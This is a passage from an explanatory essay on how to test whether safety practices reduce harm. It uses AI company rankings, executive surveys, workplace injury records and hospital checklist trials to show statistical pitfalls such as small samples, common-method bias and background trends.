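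The bias could also go the other way. If safety work makes models more capable, for instance by attracting good researchers, the poorly funded developers on the list will be those that put a lot of effort into safety. Useless safety work would then appear to double the number of incidents. Adjusting for money would remove the bias in this example, but real developers can get a capable model in many other ways, including through talent, data and luck.

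Some of the information about the nine companies is missing too. The Institute sent each company 35 questions, many about matters that companies rarely publish, such as how they handle whistleblowers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and these five also have the highest overall scores. If answering had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 126.

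Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. But answering also gives reviewers more practices to credit, and the Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Answering is also one of the 37 indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, going from an F to an A on this one would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. Z.ai, which answered, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

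A researcher who counts missing answers as "no" will therefore find that many practices correlate with whatever else the five respondents have in common.

### Nine companies and 37 indicators

Even if the nine companies were perfectly representative and we had accurate incident rates for all of them, a regression couldn't separate the effects of the 37 indicators. It would have to estimate 38 numbers, a weight for each indicator and a starting level, from nine incident rates. Infinitely many sets of weights would fit those rates perfectly, including some in which outside testing prevents most incidents and some in which it causes them. Even eight indicators would normally be enough to fit nine random numbers exactly.

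The alternative is to look at one practice at a time. Suppose each of the 37 indicators is a yes-or-no practice that four of the nine companies have, and that none has any effect. There are 126 ways to choose four companies from nine, so the chance that a practice's four adopters are exactly the four companies with the fewest incidents is 1 in 126. Across all 37 practices, the expected number of perfect matches is 37 ÷ 126, or about 0.3.

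Weaker matches are much more common. In 21 of the 126 combinations, at least three of the four adopters are among the four best performers. About six of the 37 useless practices would look at least that good by chance, and a report on "what the safest AI companies do differently" could present them as findings.

The usual safeguard against this is to require stronger evidence when running many tests. A simple correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, 37, which gives about 1 in 740. Even a perfect match, at 1 in 126, would fail. Because this test uses only the companies' ranking, no practice could pass with fewer than 12 companies, however well it worked.

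If a researcher names a single practice before seeing the incident data, a perfect match between that practice and companies' incident records would be fairly strong evidence of an association, although there could still be explanations other than the practice working. New editions of the index are of limited help because they mostly grade the same companies again. Deployers are more promising to compare, since there are thousands of hospitals and banks.

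### How many incidents does a comparison need?

Severe incidents are rare, so even a comparison of many companies may not include enough of them. Suppose that two groups of companies have equal exposure and that a practice halves the rate of severe incidents in one group. The adopters should then have a third of all the incidents, compared with half if the practice did nothing. A researcher wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time, counting errors in both directions, and detects the real effect 80 per cent of the time. The total number of incidents needed is about

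N = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.471) ÷ (1/2 − 1/3)]² ≈ 68

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 5 per cent and 80 per cent. The 0.5 and 0.471 measure the random variation in which group an incident falls into, first if the practice does nothing (√(1/2 × 1/2)) and then if it halves the rate (√(1/3 × 2/3)). The researcher needs to expect about 46 incidents among the non-adopters and 23 among the adopters, which is the total split two to one and rounded up.

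If a company without the practice has a severe incident once every ten years, each group needs 460 company-years of data. Nine companies, split as evenly as possible between the two groups, would take about a century to provide it. Detecting the effect of a practice that prevents a fifth of severe incidents would require far more data, with about 350 expected incidents among companies without the practice and 280 among those with it.

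These numbers are optimistic because they are calculated as if incidents were independent and all companies in a group had the same underlying rate. In AI, a single flaw can cause many harms. Grok's estimated three million sexualised images came from one failure at one company, so for this calculation they are closer to one incident than to three million.

Many companies will have had no severe incidents, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the true rate is r per unit of exposure, the chance of seeing no incidents in n units is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. Rates up to about 3 ÷ n therefore remain plausible, a result known as the rule of three. A deployer with no severe incidents in a million sessions could still have a true rate of up to 3 per million, and a rival that had two in a million sessions might well be safer. A developer that has gone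 three years without a catastrophe can't rule out a rate of one a year from its record alone.

### How much of an injury rate is luck?

Construction companies have this problem even though they have far more incidents to count. American companies record injuries under a common legal definition, which covers most injuries that need more than first aid. Clients choose contractors using the number of these injuries per 200,000 hours worked (about 100 full-time workers for a year). *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) tested this measure using 15 years of monthly data from ten companies.

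They give the example of a medium-sized company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours and a large one with 24 in 6 million. The rates are 1.4 and 0.8 injuries per 200,000 hours, so the large company looks almost twice as safe. But the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.69 to 2.95 for the medium-sized company and from 0.54 to 1.19 for the large one. If both companies had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

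Hallowell and colleagues also fitted models to each company's past injury rates and checked how well they predicted the rates that followed. The best model was right in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials, so they describe the rates as "96-98% random". This overstates the result, because monthly counts are small and hard to predict even if one company is consistently safer than another over ten years. Hallowell and colleagues also found that injury rates had reasonable predictive power with at least 100 months of data.

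Construction companies change their management and safety programmes so much over 100 months that Hallowell and colleagues advise against using injury rates to judge whether a safety initiative worked. They acknowledge having done this in several of their own earlier studies. AI companies change faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and has already replaced the model behind it many times, though the product's first 100 months won't end until March 2031.

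### Can near misses stand in for severe harm?

Researchers could instead compare companies on near misses and failed safety tests, which are much more common than severe harm. If there are 200 near misses for every severe incident, a comparison of nine companies that would take a century using severe incidents could take about six months using near misses.

Near misses can stand in for severe incidents only if a practice reduces both in about the same proportion. Workplace safety experts long assumed something similar, that injuries of different severity occur in fixed ratios and have the same causes, but Hallowell and colleagues found no association between companies' recorded injury rates and deaths. Deaths are so rare that the study could have missed a real link, but its result is a reason to check the assumption before relying on it.

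In AI, common failures and severe ones may well have different causes. A filter that halved the number of harmful answers ordinary users receive by accident would look very effective in a study of near misses, even if it did nothing to stop the few determined attackers who cause the worst harm.

A practice can also work by turning severe incidents into near misses. Suppose a company's AI agents attempt 100 dangerous actions a year, of which 20 cause harm and 80 are near misses. The company then requires a person to approve risky actions, and the next year only 5 of 100 attempts cause harm. Near misses have risen from 80 to 95, so a researcher who counted only near misses would conclude that human approval is dangerous. Counting all attempts would show no effect, because the total is still 100.

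Failed safety tests are easier to compare across companies than near misses, because researchers can run the same tests on every company's models and count the failures in the same way. But the tests have to resemble what goes wrong in use. Grok's benchmark scores in the AI Safety Index were no worse than Gemini's and did not predict the scandal over Grok's images. The Future of Life Institute itself says to treat benchmark performance as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture".

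Near misses are most useful when only luck prevented harm. An agent that deletes a customer's database has made the same mistake whether or not the customer had a backup. A researcher studying whether better testing prevents such mistakes can reasonably count every deletion, including those that did no lasting damage.

In less obvious cases, researchers can check whether practices that reduced near misses also reduced severe harm, if there are enough severe incidents to measure. Leaks of personal data happen often enough for this. Researchers can't run the same check for a catastrophe that has never happened, so any argument that a particular near miss is a warning of one has to be based on an understanding of how the catastrophe would come about.

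## How far can organisations' accounts of their own safety be trusted?

Surveys can reach far more organisations than the nine in the AI Safety Index. Consulting firms have surveyed executives at hundreds of large companies that deploy AI, and they report that "responsible AI" (their name for practices meant to keep AI safe, fair and accountable) benefits companies. But in these surveys, the same executive typically reports both the company's practices and its results.

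### Three surveys of executives

The boldest claim comes from *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era*, a 2025 report by the Indian IT services company Infosys. Of the 1,500 executives it surveyed, 95 per cent said their company had had at least one AI incident in the past two years. Infosys rated 25 companies, just under 2 per cent, as "leaders" because they met its standards in all four areas it scored. The leaders reported financial losses 39 per cent lower and incidents 18 per cent less severe than the companies rated below them.

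The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) found that executives whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34 per cent more likely to report improved revenue growth. Revenue growth is weak evidence of whether monitoring prevents incidents. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), organisations that invested at least $25 million in responsible AI had higher maturity scores and were far more likely to report that AI had changed their operating profit by over 5 per cent. Few small companies can spend $25 million on this, so company size may explain some of the difference.

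| | Infosys | EY | McKinsey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 1,500 executives at companies with revenue over $1 billion | 975 executives at companies with revenue over $1 billion | About 500 organisations |
| Who answered | Directors and top executives involved in AI | Top executives with some responsibility for AI | People with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment |
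| Measure of practices | Questions on trust, risk, governance and sustainability | Adoption of nine measures | Four maturity levels in five areas |
| Measure of results | Reported losses, types of incident and severity | Reported losses and business gains | Reported incidents and business gains |
| Leading group | 25 companies | Companies with live monitoring, number not given | Companies investing $25 million or more, number not given |
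| What the publisher sells | AI risk software and consulting | Auditing and consulting | Consulting |

Twenty-five companies is a very small sample for estimating an average loss. The typical company in the Infosys sample reported losing about $800,000 over two years. If the 25 leaders lost 39 per cent less than that on average, they lost about $12 million in total, and one more loss of $8 million at any of them would have erased the difference.

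It's also unclear what the 39 per cent measures, because Infosys describes it both as lower losses and as a lower cost per incident. A company that has five incidents at 61 per cent of the usual cost loses about as much as one that has three at full cost. The difference matters because Infosys found that companies with higher scores tended to have experienced more kinds of incident, although the very highest scorers had experienced fewer. Infosys explains this tendency by saying that many companies improve their practices after incidents, which is reverse causation.

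Infosys published an awkward result too. Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16 per cent higher losses than those with smaller teams. Infosys attributes this to the larger number of AI projects at these companies and to better detection of problems. That is reasonable, since they ran at least 24 per cent more projects, so their losses per project were probably lower. But on its summary page, *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential*, Infosys writes that good practice "leads to" the 39 per cent drop. Both results are correlations from the same survey, and Infosys looked for other explanations only for the one that was bad for business. (The full report does concede, in an appendix, that its correlations have several possible explanations.)

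The surveys also differ from each other by far more than 39 per cent. About 8 per cent of organisations in McKinsey's survey reported AI incidents, compared with 95 per cent in Infosys's, and 99 per cent of companies in EY's reported financial losses from AI risks. The EY companies that had losses lost $4.4 million on average, more than five times the Infosys figure. Reported safety practices vary as much. Companies in EY's survey had adopted seven of its nine measures on average, while only 4 per cent of those in Infosys's had adopted at least five of its seven. Differences in the questions and samples presumably account for most of this. But if the wording of a question can change the share of companies reporting incidents twelvefold, a modest difference between two groups of companies could arise because their executives understood "incident" differently.

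### When one person rates both practices and results

If some executives take a rosy view of everything about their company, they will tend to report both good practices and good results, while more pessimistic executives at other companies will tend to report neither. Reported practices and results will then be correlated across companies even if the actual practices and results are unrelated. Researchers call this distortion common-method bias because the same method, here one person's opinion, supplied both measurements.

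To see how large it can be, score results so that higher is better, and split each answer into three parts:

answer about practices = true practices + optimism + noise

answer about results = true results + optimism + noise

Scale each answer so that its variance, the usual measure of variation, is 1. Suppose optimism supplies a third of the variance in each answer, and the true practices, the true results and the noise are all unrelated. Optimism is then the only thing the two answers share, so their covariance is 1/3, and the correlation is

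(1/3) ÷ (√1 × √1) ≈ 0.33

With 1,500 respondents, a correlation of 0.33 would be statistically significant by any ordinary test. A larger survey would make the estimate more precise but would not correct for the executives' optimism.

The same thing can happen with yes-or-no answers. Suppose that half of 1,000 executives are optimists. Among the optimists, 80 per cent say they have live monitoring and 72 per cent say revenue growth has improved, compared with 40 and 36 per cent among the rest. Within each half, the two answers are unrelated. Of the 600 executives who report monitoring, 360 report better revenue growth, or 60 per cent. Of the other 400, 180 do, or 45 per cent. Executives who report monitoring are therefore a third more likely to report better revenue growth, almost exactly EY's result, and the overall share is 54 per cent, as in EY's survey. The example assumes that optimism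 has a large effect, making executives twice as likely to say yes to each question. I wouldn't assume that it explains all of EY's finding, but I can't rule that out from EY's figures.

How much of the variation in real surveys comes from the method is disputed. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, average seven earlier analyses and get 24 per cent, with 41 per cent coming from the thing researchers meant to measure and most of the rest from random error. If the method affects both answers in the same way, these averages imply

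observed correlation ≈ 0.41 × true correlation + 0.24

A true correlation of zero would appear as 0.24, and a true correlation of −0.3, where companies with more of the practice do worse, would appear as about +0.12. A true correlation of 0.41 would appear unchanged because the two errors cancel, and one of 0.8 would appear as 0.57.

Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, think the danger is exaggerated. They reviewed 1,710 studies from six journals and found few in which the usual statistical checks detected serious distortion. They also cite simulations in which the method had to supply over 60 per cent of the variation before it inflated correlations, because random error also lowers them. This is reassuring if practices and results really are related, but less so when the question is whether they are related at all, because random error can't weaken a real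 correlation that doesn't exist. They add that the bias is less likely to create false findings in regressions with many variables, but the headline figures from Infosys and EY each compare only two variables.

The bias can also make safeguards look harmful, because an executive who follows AI failures closely may know of both more safeguards and more incidents. Results can influence opinions of practices too, as Beus and colleagues suggested for injuries and safety climate. After a year with few incidents, an executive may conclude that the company's controls are good.

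Infosys tried to limit optimism by asking mostly factual questions, such as which techniques a company uses. Such questions leave less room for optimism than asking companies to rate their safety from one to five. But executives may not know the facts. When EY asked respondents to pick suitable controls for five AI risks, only 12 per cent on average answered correctly, and chief risk officers did no better (11 per cent).

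### From a written policy to actual harm

Even a candid and well-informed executive may not describe what a researcher wants to know. For example, a bank might require staff to review every loan application its AI system rejects. Half the branches may ignore this policy, which is a gap between policy and implementation. Where staff do carry out the reviews, they may spend ten seconds on each and approve whatever the system decided, which is a gap between implementation and quality. Executives who are asked in a survey whether they have human review will usually answer about the policy.

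The same detection and reporting biases that distort incident counts also create two gaps in accounts of harm. If the system wrongly rejects 200 people in a year, the bank may know about 40 of them and tell its regulator about 10. The gap between known and disclosed incidents is then 30, and the gap between disclosed incidents and true harm is 190.

### What companies' documents show

Researchers can avoid relying on executives' opinions by scoring what companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies that had signed eight commitments on AI safety, security and trust in 2023 and 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per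 cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 per cent, but two people guessing at random, each saying yes 53 per cent of the time, would agree on about half. The team settled the 117 disagreements by discussion and attributed many of them to vague commitments, such as a promise to protect children.

Companies did worst at showing that they protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Their average score was 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give it as 22.9, which is impossible given the companies' scores.) Eleven of the 16 scored zero, meaning that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security may say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish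 what they were doing.

High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking and related methods of tracing AI-generated content, but several passed because they make no audio or image models, so the commitment didn't apply to them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

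In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0 to 100 per cent. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12 would have scored 54 per cent. (SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24 per cent.)

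Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they took the frameworks at face value, so a company with strong practices gets a low score if its document is thin, and one that breaks detailed promises still gets a high score. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a report on its test results, despite a commitment to share them. They also scored whether a process exists, not whether it is any good, so a company can earn credit for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything.

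Scoring a document can still show what a company has promised, whether the promise is precise enough for anyone to notice if the company breaks it, and whether a new version is weaker than the last. The figure of 54 per cent shows that companies could promise much more without inventing anything. Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the gap could make AI substantially safer, but this assumes that better frameworks reduce risk, and a regulator would want that assumption tested.

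Scores based on companies' safety documents may become harder to interpret as laws start to refer to those documents. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones. If a company deleted a commitment it had been breaking, its score would fall even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

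### The injuries missing from company logs

Workplace safety researchers have been able to measure how much companies underreport injuries, because American employers must keep an injury log that can be checked against other records. A research group at Washington State University explains that injuries can go unreported at two stages, because workers may not tell their employer and employers may not tell the regulator.

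Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) studied 37 construction companies with 2,400 workers at the site of a large semiconductor factory. They compared the injuries in the companies' logs with those reported to the project's insurance programme, according to *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013). According to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, companies with a poor safety climate left out 81 per cent of the injuries that belonged in the log, while companies with a good one left out 47 per cent.

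If two such companies each had 100 injuries of this kind, the one with the poor climate would log 19 and the other 53. The company with the poor climate could therefore have more than two and a half times as many injuries as the other and still log fewer.

Insurance records miss injuries that workers never mentioned, so the true gaps may be larger. Moore and colleagues also describe a study by Pransky and colleagues that used manufacturing workers' own accounts. Thirty per cent said an injury had caused them to miss work or restricted what they could do, but the company logs contained an injury for only 5 per cent. The researchers concluded that managers' unrealistic targets for the number of recorded injuries discouraged honest reporting. A systematic review, *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, found that under-reporting is common but that its measured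 size depends on the method.

An AI company that pays bonuses for a low incident count could expect the same result. Its executives might then report that count in a survey in good faith.

### Why ask companies at all?

Some safety practices are nearly invisible from outside a company. An outsider can test a model for harmful answers, but only insiders know whether an engineer can delay a release or whether managers read the alerts from a monitoring system. Researchers who refuse to ask insiders can study only the practices that are visible from outside.

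People also answer candidly when they have little to lose. Moore and colleagues posted a questionnaire to 614 union members, and the 135 who replied sent their answers directly to the researchers rather than through an employer. Of these, 27 per cent admitted they had failed to report an injury at some point. Most of them said the injury had been small, but a quarter had feared that contractors wouldn't hire them again. Company logs could not have supplied this information. Similarly, almost all the executives EY surveyed anonymously admitted to losses from AI, whereas companies had mentioned fewer than 2 per cent of publicly known AI incidents in their securities filings.

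Asking people about events and practices is more defensible than asking them about causes. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, an earlier survey of more than 750 leaders, found that 22 per cent of companies that had invested in responsible AI reported fewer incidents as a benefit. But neither executives nor researchers can observe how many incidents a company would have had without the investment.

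### Better ways to check

Making a survey compulsory, as Israel did with its survey of cyber attacks, reduces the selection bias that arises when only proud or worried companies reply. Respondents can still be wrong or optimistic, and the same person may still answer every question.

Researchers can check some safety practices without relying on what organisations say about themselves. They have scanned web hosts for outdated software, and they can test AI models in much the same way. These tests can also show how well a safeguard works, since a filter that blocks few harmful requests is a poor filter whatever the company has promised. But this method works only for practices that have effects that can be observed from outside the company.

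Auditors can check on site whether staff follow a policy, and they should talk to staff as well as managers. After the US Government Accountability Office found widespread under-reporting of injuries, it recommended that inspectors interview workers in every audit of an employer's injury records, and the safety regulator agreed, according to a news story reposted by the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2009). An AI auditor could likewise ask engineers when a safety test last delayed a release. But audits are expensive, and a company that picks its own auditor may pick a lenient one.

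When comparing practices with results, I think the most useful step is to get the two from separate sources. In the example with a correlation of 0.33, replacing the executive's account of results with insurance claims would reduce the expected correlation to zero, because the executive's optimism would no longer affect both measurements. Asking one person about practices and a colleague about results helps less, since colleagues tend to share a view of their employer. If their optimism had a correlation of 0.5, the false correlation would be about 0.17.

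If one optimistic respondent reports both a company's practices and its incidents, a useless practice can look effective. Using separate sources for each reduces this problem, but it doesn't deal with confounders such as good management, and companies may still exaggerate their practices. If the companies that exaggerate are otherwise typical, an effective practice will look weaker than it is. Suppose a practice halves the risk of an incident from 20 to 10 per cent, but half of the companies that claim to have it don't. The claimants' average risk is then 15 per cent, so the practice appears to cut risk by only a quarter.

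## How did hospitals find out which safety practices work?

Hospital researchers can count deaths and infections without asking managers how safe their hospital is. But many of the best-known studies of hospital safety practices compared hospitals before and after a change without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Researchers later retested several of these practices with better designs and found some of the benefits again, but not others.

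### A checklist in eight hospitals

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm who the patient is and which operation they are doing, introduce themselves, check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and count the needles and sponges.

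Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Canada to Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Major complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent of patients, and deaths from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009), the UK, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had set up national checklist programmes by the time the results came out.

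A before-and-after study uses the old rate to estimate what the new rate would have been without the practice. If complications were already falling because of better anaesthetics, that decline would also look like an effect of the checklist. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit the effect of any gradual trend, and they noted that complication rates in a large American surgical database barely changed in 2007. These are good arguments against a slow trend, but they don't rule out an effect from the other changes that began at the same time as the checklist. Before introducing it, the researchers told each hospital where its care was deficient, and they also visited and helped with training. Each hospital had a local project leader and management support.

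The results for individual hospitals are a further reason for caution. Haynes and colleagues recorded how often staff carried out all of six basic safety steps, such as checking the patient's airway. Three hospitals had a statistically significant fall in complications:

| | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
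| Site 1 (high-income country) | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Site 5 (low- or middle-income) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| Site 7 (low- or middle-income) | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |

Site 7's results are what you would expect if the checklist works. Site 5 never managed all six steps, but it raised the share of patients given antibiotics properly from 30 to 96 per cent, which plausibly explains why its wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The site had 9 per cent of the patients and accounts for over a third of the overall fall in complications, though the fall was still significant without it. Site 1 is harder to explain, because complications fell by 40 per cent while use of the six steps hardly changed. The team briefings that came with the checklist may have helped, but nobody could measure how consistently staff held them. Something unrelated to the checklist could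 also have been responsible.

### Ontario requires checklists

In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals during three months before and three months after each adopted a checklist. Their sample of about 109,000 operations before and 106,000 after was the largest of the 13 studies reviewed in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The adjusted risk of complications went from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent and the risk of death from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

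Low statistical power can't explain most of the disagreement with the first study. Ontario's 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds of a complication runs from a 10 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase, which rules out a fall close to the 36 per cent seen in the eight hospitals. Low power is a bigger problem for deaths, where the interval runs from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase. A real fall from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent would be a worthwhile improvement, with about 64 fewer deaths in three months, but even a study this large can't establish whether the fall was real.

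If care was improving anyway at the eight hospitals, that could partly explain why the two results differ. But the Ontario study had no control group either, so its only advantages are that it was much larger and covered ordinary hospitals. If outcomes in Ontario were getting worse for other reasons, that could have hidden a benefit, although there is no obvious reason to expect such a trend over a few months.

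The hospitals differed too. Those in the first study had more complications to prevent, although the two studies counted complications too differently for a direct comparison. Complications also fell from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent at the four sites in high-income countries, so poor countries having more room to improve is not the whole explanation. It may matter more that all eight hospitals had someone leading the project and managers who backed it. Ontario's requirement also applied to hospitals where staff had little interest in a checklist, and some of them may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

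In Scotland, by contrast, deaths among surgical patients fell by 36.6 per cent in relative terms during a period that included the national checklist programme, according to the same review, with no similar trend among non-surgical patients. The non-surgical patients serve as a control group, which makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals an unlikely explanation, but this comparison can't rule out improvements in surgery unrelated to the checklist.

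### Why staggered starts help

With a control group, researchers can use difference-in-differences to remove any trend that both groups share. Control groups are hard to arrange in surgery. Haynes and colleagues decided against randomly assigning the checklist to some operating rooms because staff would have carried the habit from one room to another. Hospitals may also refuse to go without a practice they expect to save lives.

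In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit eventually gets the practice, but a lottery decides the order in which they start. Units that are still waiting act as the control group for those that have begun. Suppose three hospitals all start with a complication rate of 10 per cent, which is falling by one point a quarter for unrelated reasons, and the practice takes off another two points. Bold figures are quarters with the practice:

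| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 10% | **7%** | **6%** | **5%** |
| Hospital B | 10% | 9% | **6%** | **5%** |
| Hospital C | 10% | 9% | 8% | **5%** |

The bold figures average 5.7 per cent and the others average 9.3, so a crude comparison gives a benefit of 3.7 points instead of the true 2. This is because the bold figures come mostly from later quarters, when rates were lower anyway. Comparing hospitals within the same quarter gives the right answer. In quarter 2, Hospital A is two points below B and C, and in quarter 3, A and B are two points below C. Quarter 4 can't be used this way because no hospital is still waiting. The random order matters because the keenest hospitals would otherwise tend to go first.

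Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a trial of this kind in Norway. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals adopted the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart, in an order drawn by lot. Here are its results beside those of the other two studies:

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
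| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Before and after | Before and after a public mandate | Random order of starting |
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 | 2 (five specialties) |
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | About 109,000 | 2,212 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | About 106,000 | 3,083 |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% | 1.6% to 1.0% |

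So the strongest of the three designs gave a result for complications close to that of the weakest. The fall in deaths was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and the trial was too small to determine whether the practice reduces deaths.

The raw fall from 19.9 to 12.4 per cent has the same flaw as the crude comparison of the three invented hospitals. Orthopaedics also started first, so low-risk orthopaedic patients made up more of the later group. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for the date, the specialty and how ill the patients were, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the checklist (2.0, 95 per cent interval 1.4 to 2.9). Once the analysis included the checklist, there was no sign of a remaining trend over time. Ward doctors and surgeons recorded complications routinely, without knowing which outcomes the trial would use, which should limit detection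 bias.

The trial still has weaknesses. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, criticises it for unbalanced groups and for leaving out operations where staff didn't follow the checklist. The second problem is easy to correct, because Haugen and colleagues also report the figure for all operations, 12.4 per cent, which the table uses instead of their headline figure of 11.5. The small number of specialties is a more serious problem. The trial covered 5,295 operations, but the lottery assigned only five starting dates, one for each specialty. The analysis made no allowance for complications rising and falling together within a specialty, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests. The three specialties at the larger hospital also started before the two at the smaller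 one, so for part of the trial the only specialties still waiting were in a different hospital.

A larger trial would have been useful, but in some countries it was no longer possible. Haugen and colleagues point out that the checklist had become national policy in the UK, so no hospitals there were left to serve as controls.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive-care patients often have a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. The well-known precautions are washing hands, cleaning the skin with antiseptic, covering the patient with sterile drapes, avoiding inserting the tube in the groin, and removing it as soon as possible. In 2004 a programme at 103 intensive-care units in Michigan combined these steps with efforts to change how staff worked together.

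*Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* recounts that Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported a 66 per cent fall in infections, and that typical units had none 18 months into the programme. The average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per thousand catheter days (a catheter day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The study compared rates before and after the programme and had no control group, but the fall was large enough to persuade other countries to try the same thing.

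England's version, called Matching Michigan, ran from 2009 to 2011 and aimed to reach the Michigan rate of 1.4. Nearly every intensive-care unit in the country took part. The average rate in adult units fell by 60 per cent, from 3.7 to 1.48, but further analysis cast doubt on whether this was a second success for the programme.

However, units joined in groups at different times, though not in random order. If the training had caused the fall, units still waiting for it should have stayed near the original rate. Instead, each new group entered at about the level the previous group had reached after its training. The decline also didn't speed up once a group had been trained. Infections that patients picked up before reaching intensive care fell in parallel, even though the programme didn't target them.

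This suggests that most of the fall would have happened without the programme. English hospitals were already under heavy pressure to reduce infections, and many had introduced better antiseptics and hand rub before it began. But units waiting to join could read the training material on a public website, and some may have worked harder because they knew their turn was coming. The programme may therefore have caused some of the improvement in these control units, in which case the comparison would understate its effect. Units also reported their own infections, and the number of blood tests per patient day varied eightfold among the units that the evaluators checked, so detection bias could distort these counts as it does counts of blood clots.

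Matching Michigan casts doubt on whether a hospital gained much from joining this programme when others were adopting the same precautions, such as washing hands and using sterile drapes, without it. The study is not evidence that those precautions are useless, and they may well have caused the national decline.

It also doesn't show that Michigan's results were mostly due to a background trend. Michigan began with a much higher infection rate, and the English programme came after years of other efforts. In Spain, the risk of infection fell by 50 per cent within 18 months of a similar programme starting at 192 units in 2009. *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* found that, in one Spanish region, catheter infections fell in intensive care while infections from some types of catheter rose on ordinary wards. That pattern is hard to explain by a trend across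 whole hospitals, but the region had several prevention programmes and the study can't separate their effects.

### Control hospitals that improved as much

The Safer Patients Initiative tried to improve many things at once, including leadership, infection control, prescribing, and the monitoring of patients who might be getting worse. The Health Foundation, a British charity, paid for it and commissioned independent evaluations of both phases. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011) compared nine hospitals in the second phase with nine similar ones outside it.

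The programme hospitals improved in many ways. They monitored patients' vital signs more often and used far more soap and hand rub, and their rates of two hospital infections, MRSA and *Clostridium difficile*, fell sharply. The control hospitals improved in the same ways by similar amounts. In a before-and-after study, all of the programme hospitals' improvements would have appeared to result from the programme. Benning and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion could have been different without the control group.

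Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this a "rising tide". The public concern that leads some people to design and evaluate a programme also leads others to start fixing the problem. Such trends are therefore especially likely when researchers test a fashionable practice. Control hospitals can also improve by copying the programme, so Chen and colleagues looked for ways to distinguish copying from a rising tide. Copying is unlikely in this case, because the evaluators chose the control hospitals afterwards and took their data from existing records. Infections were also falling across England.

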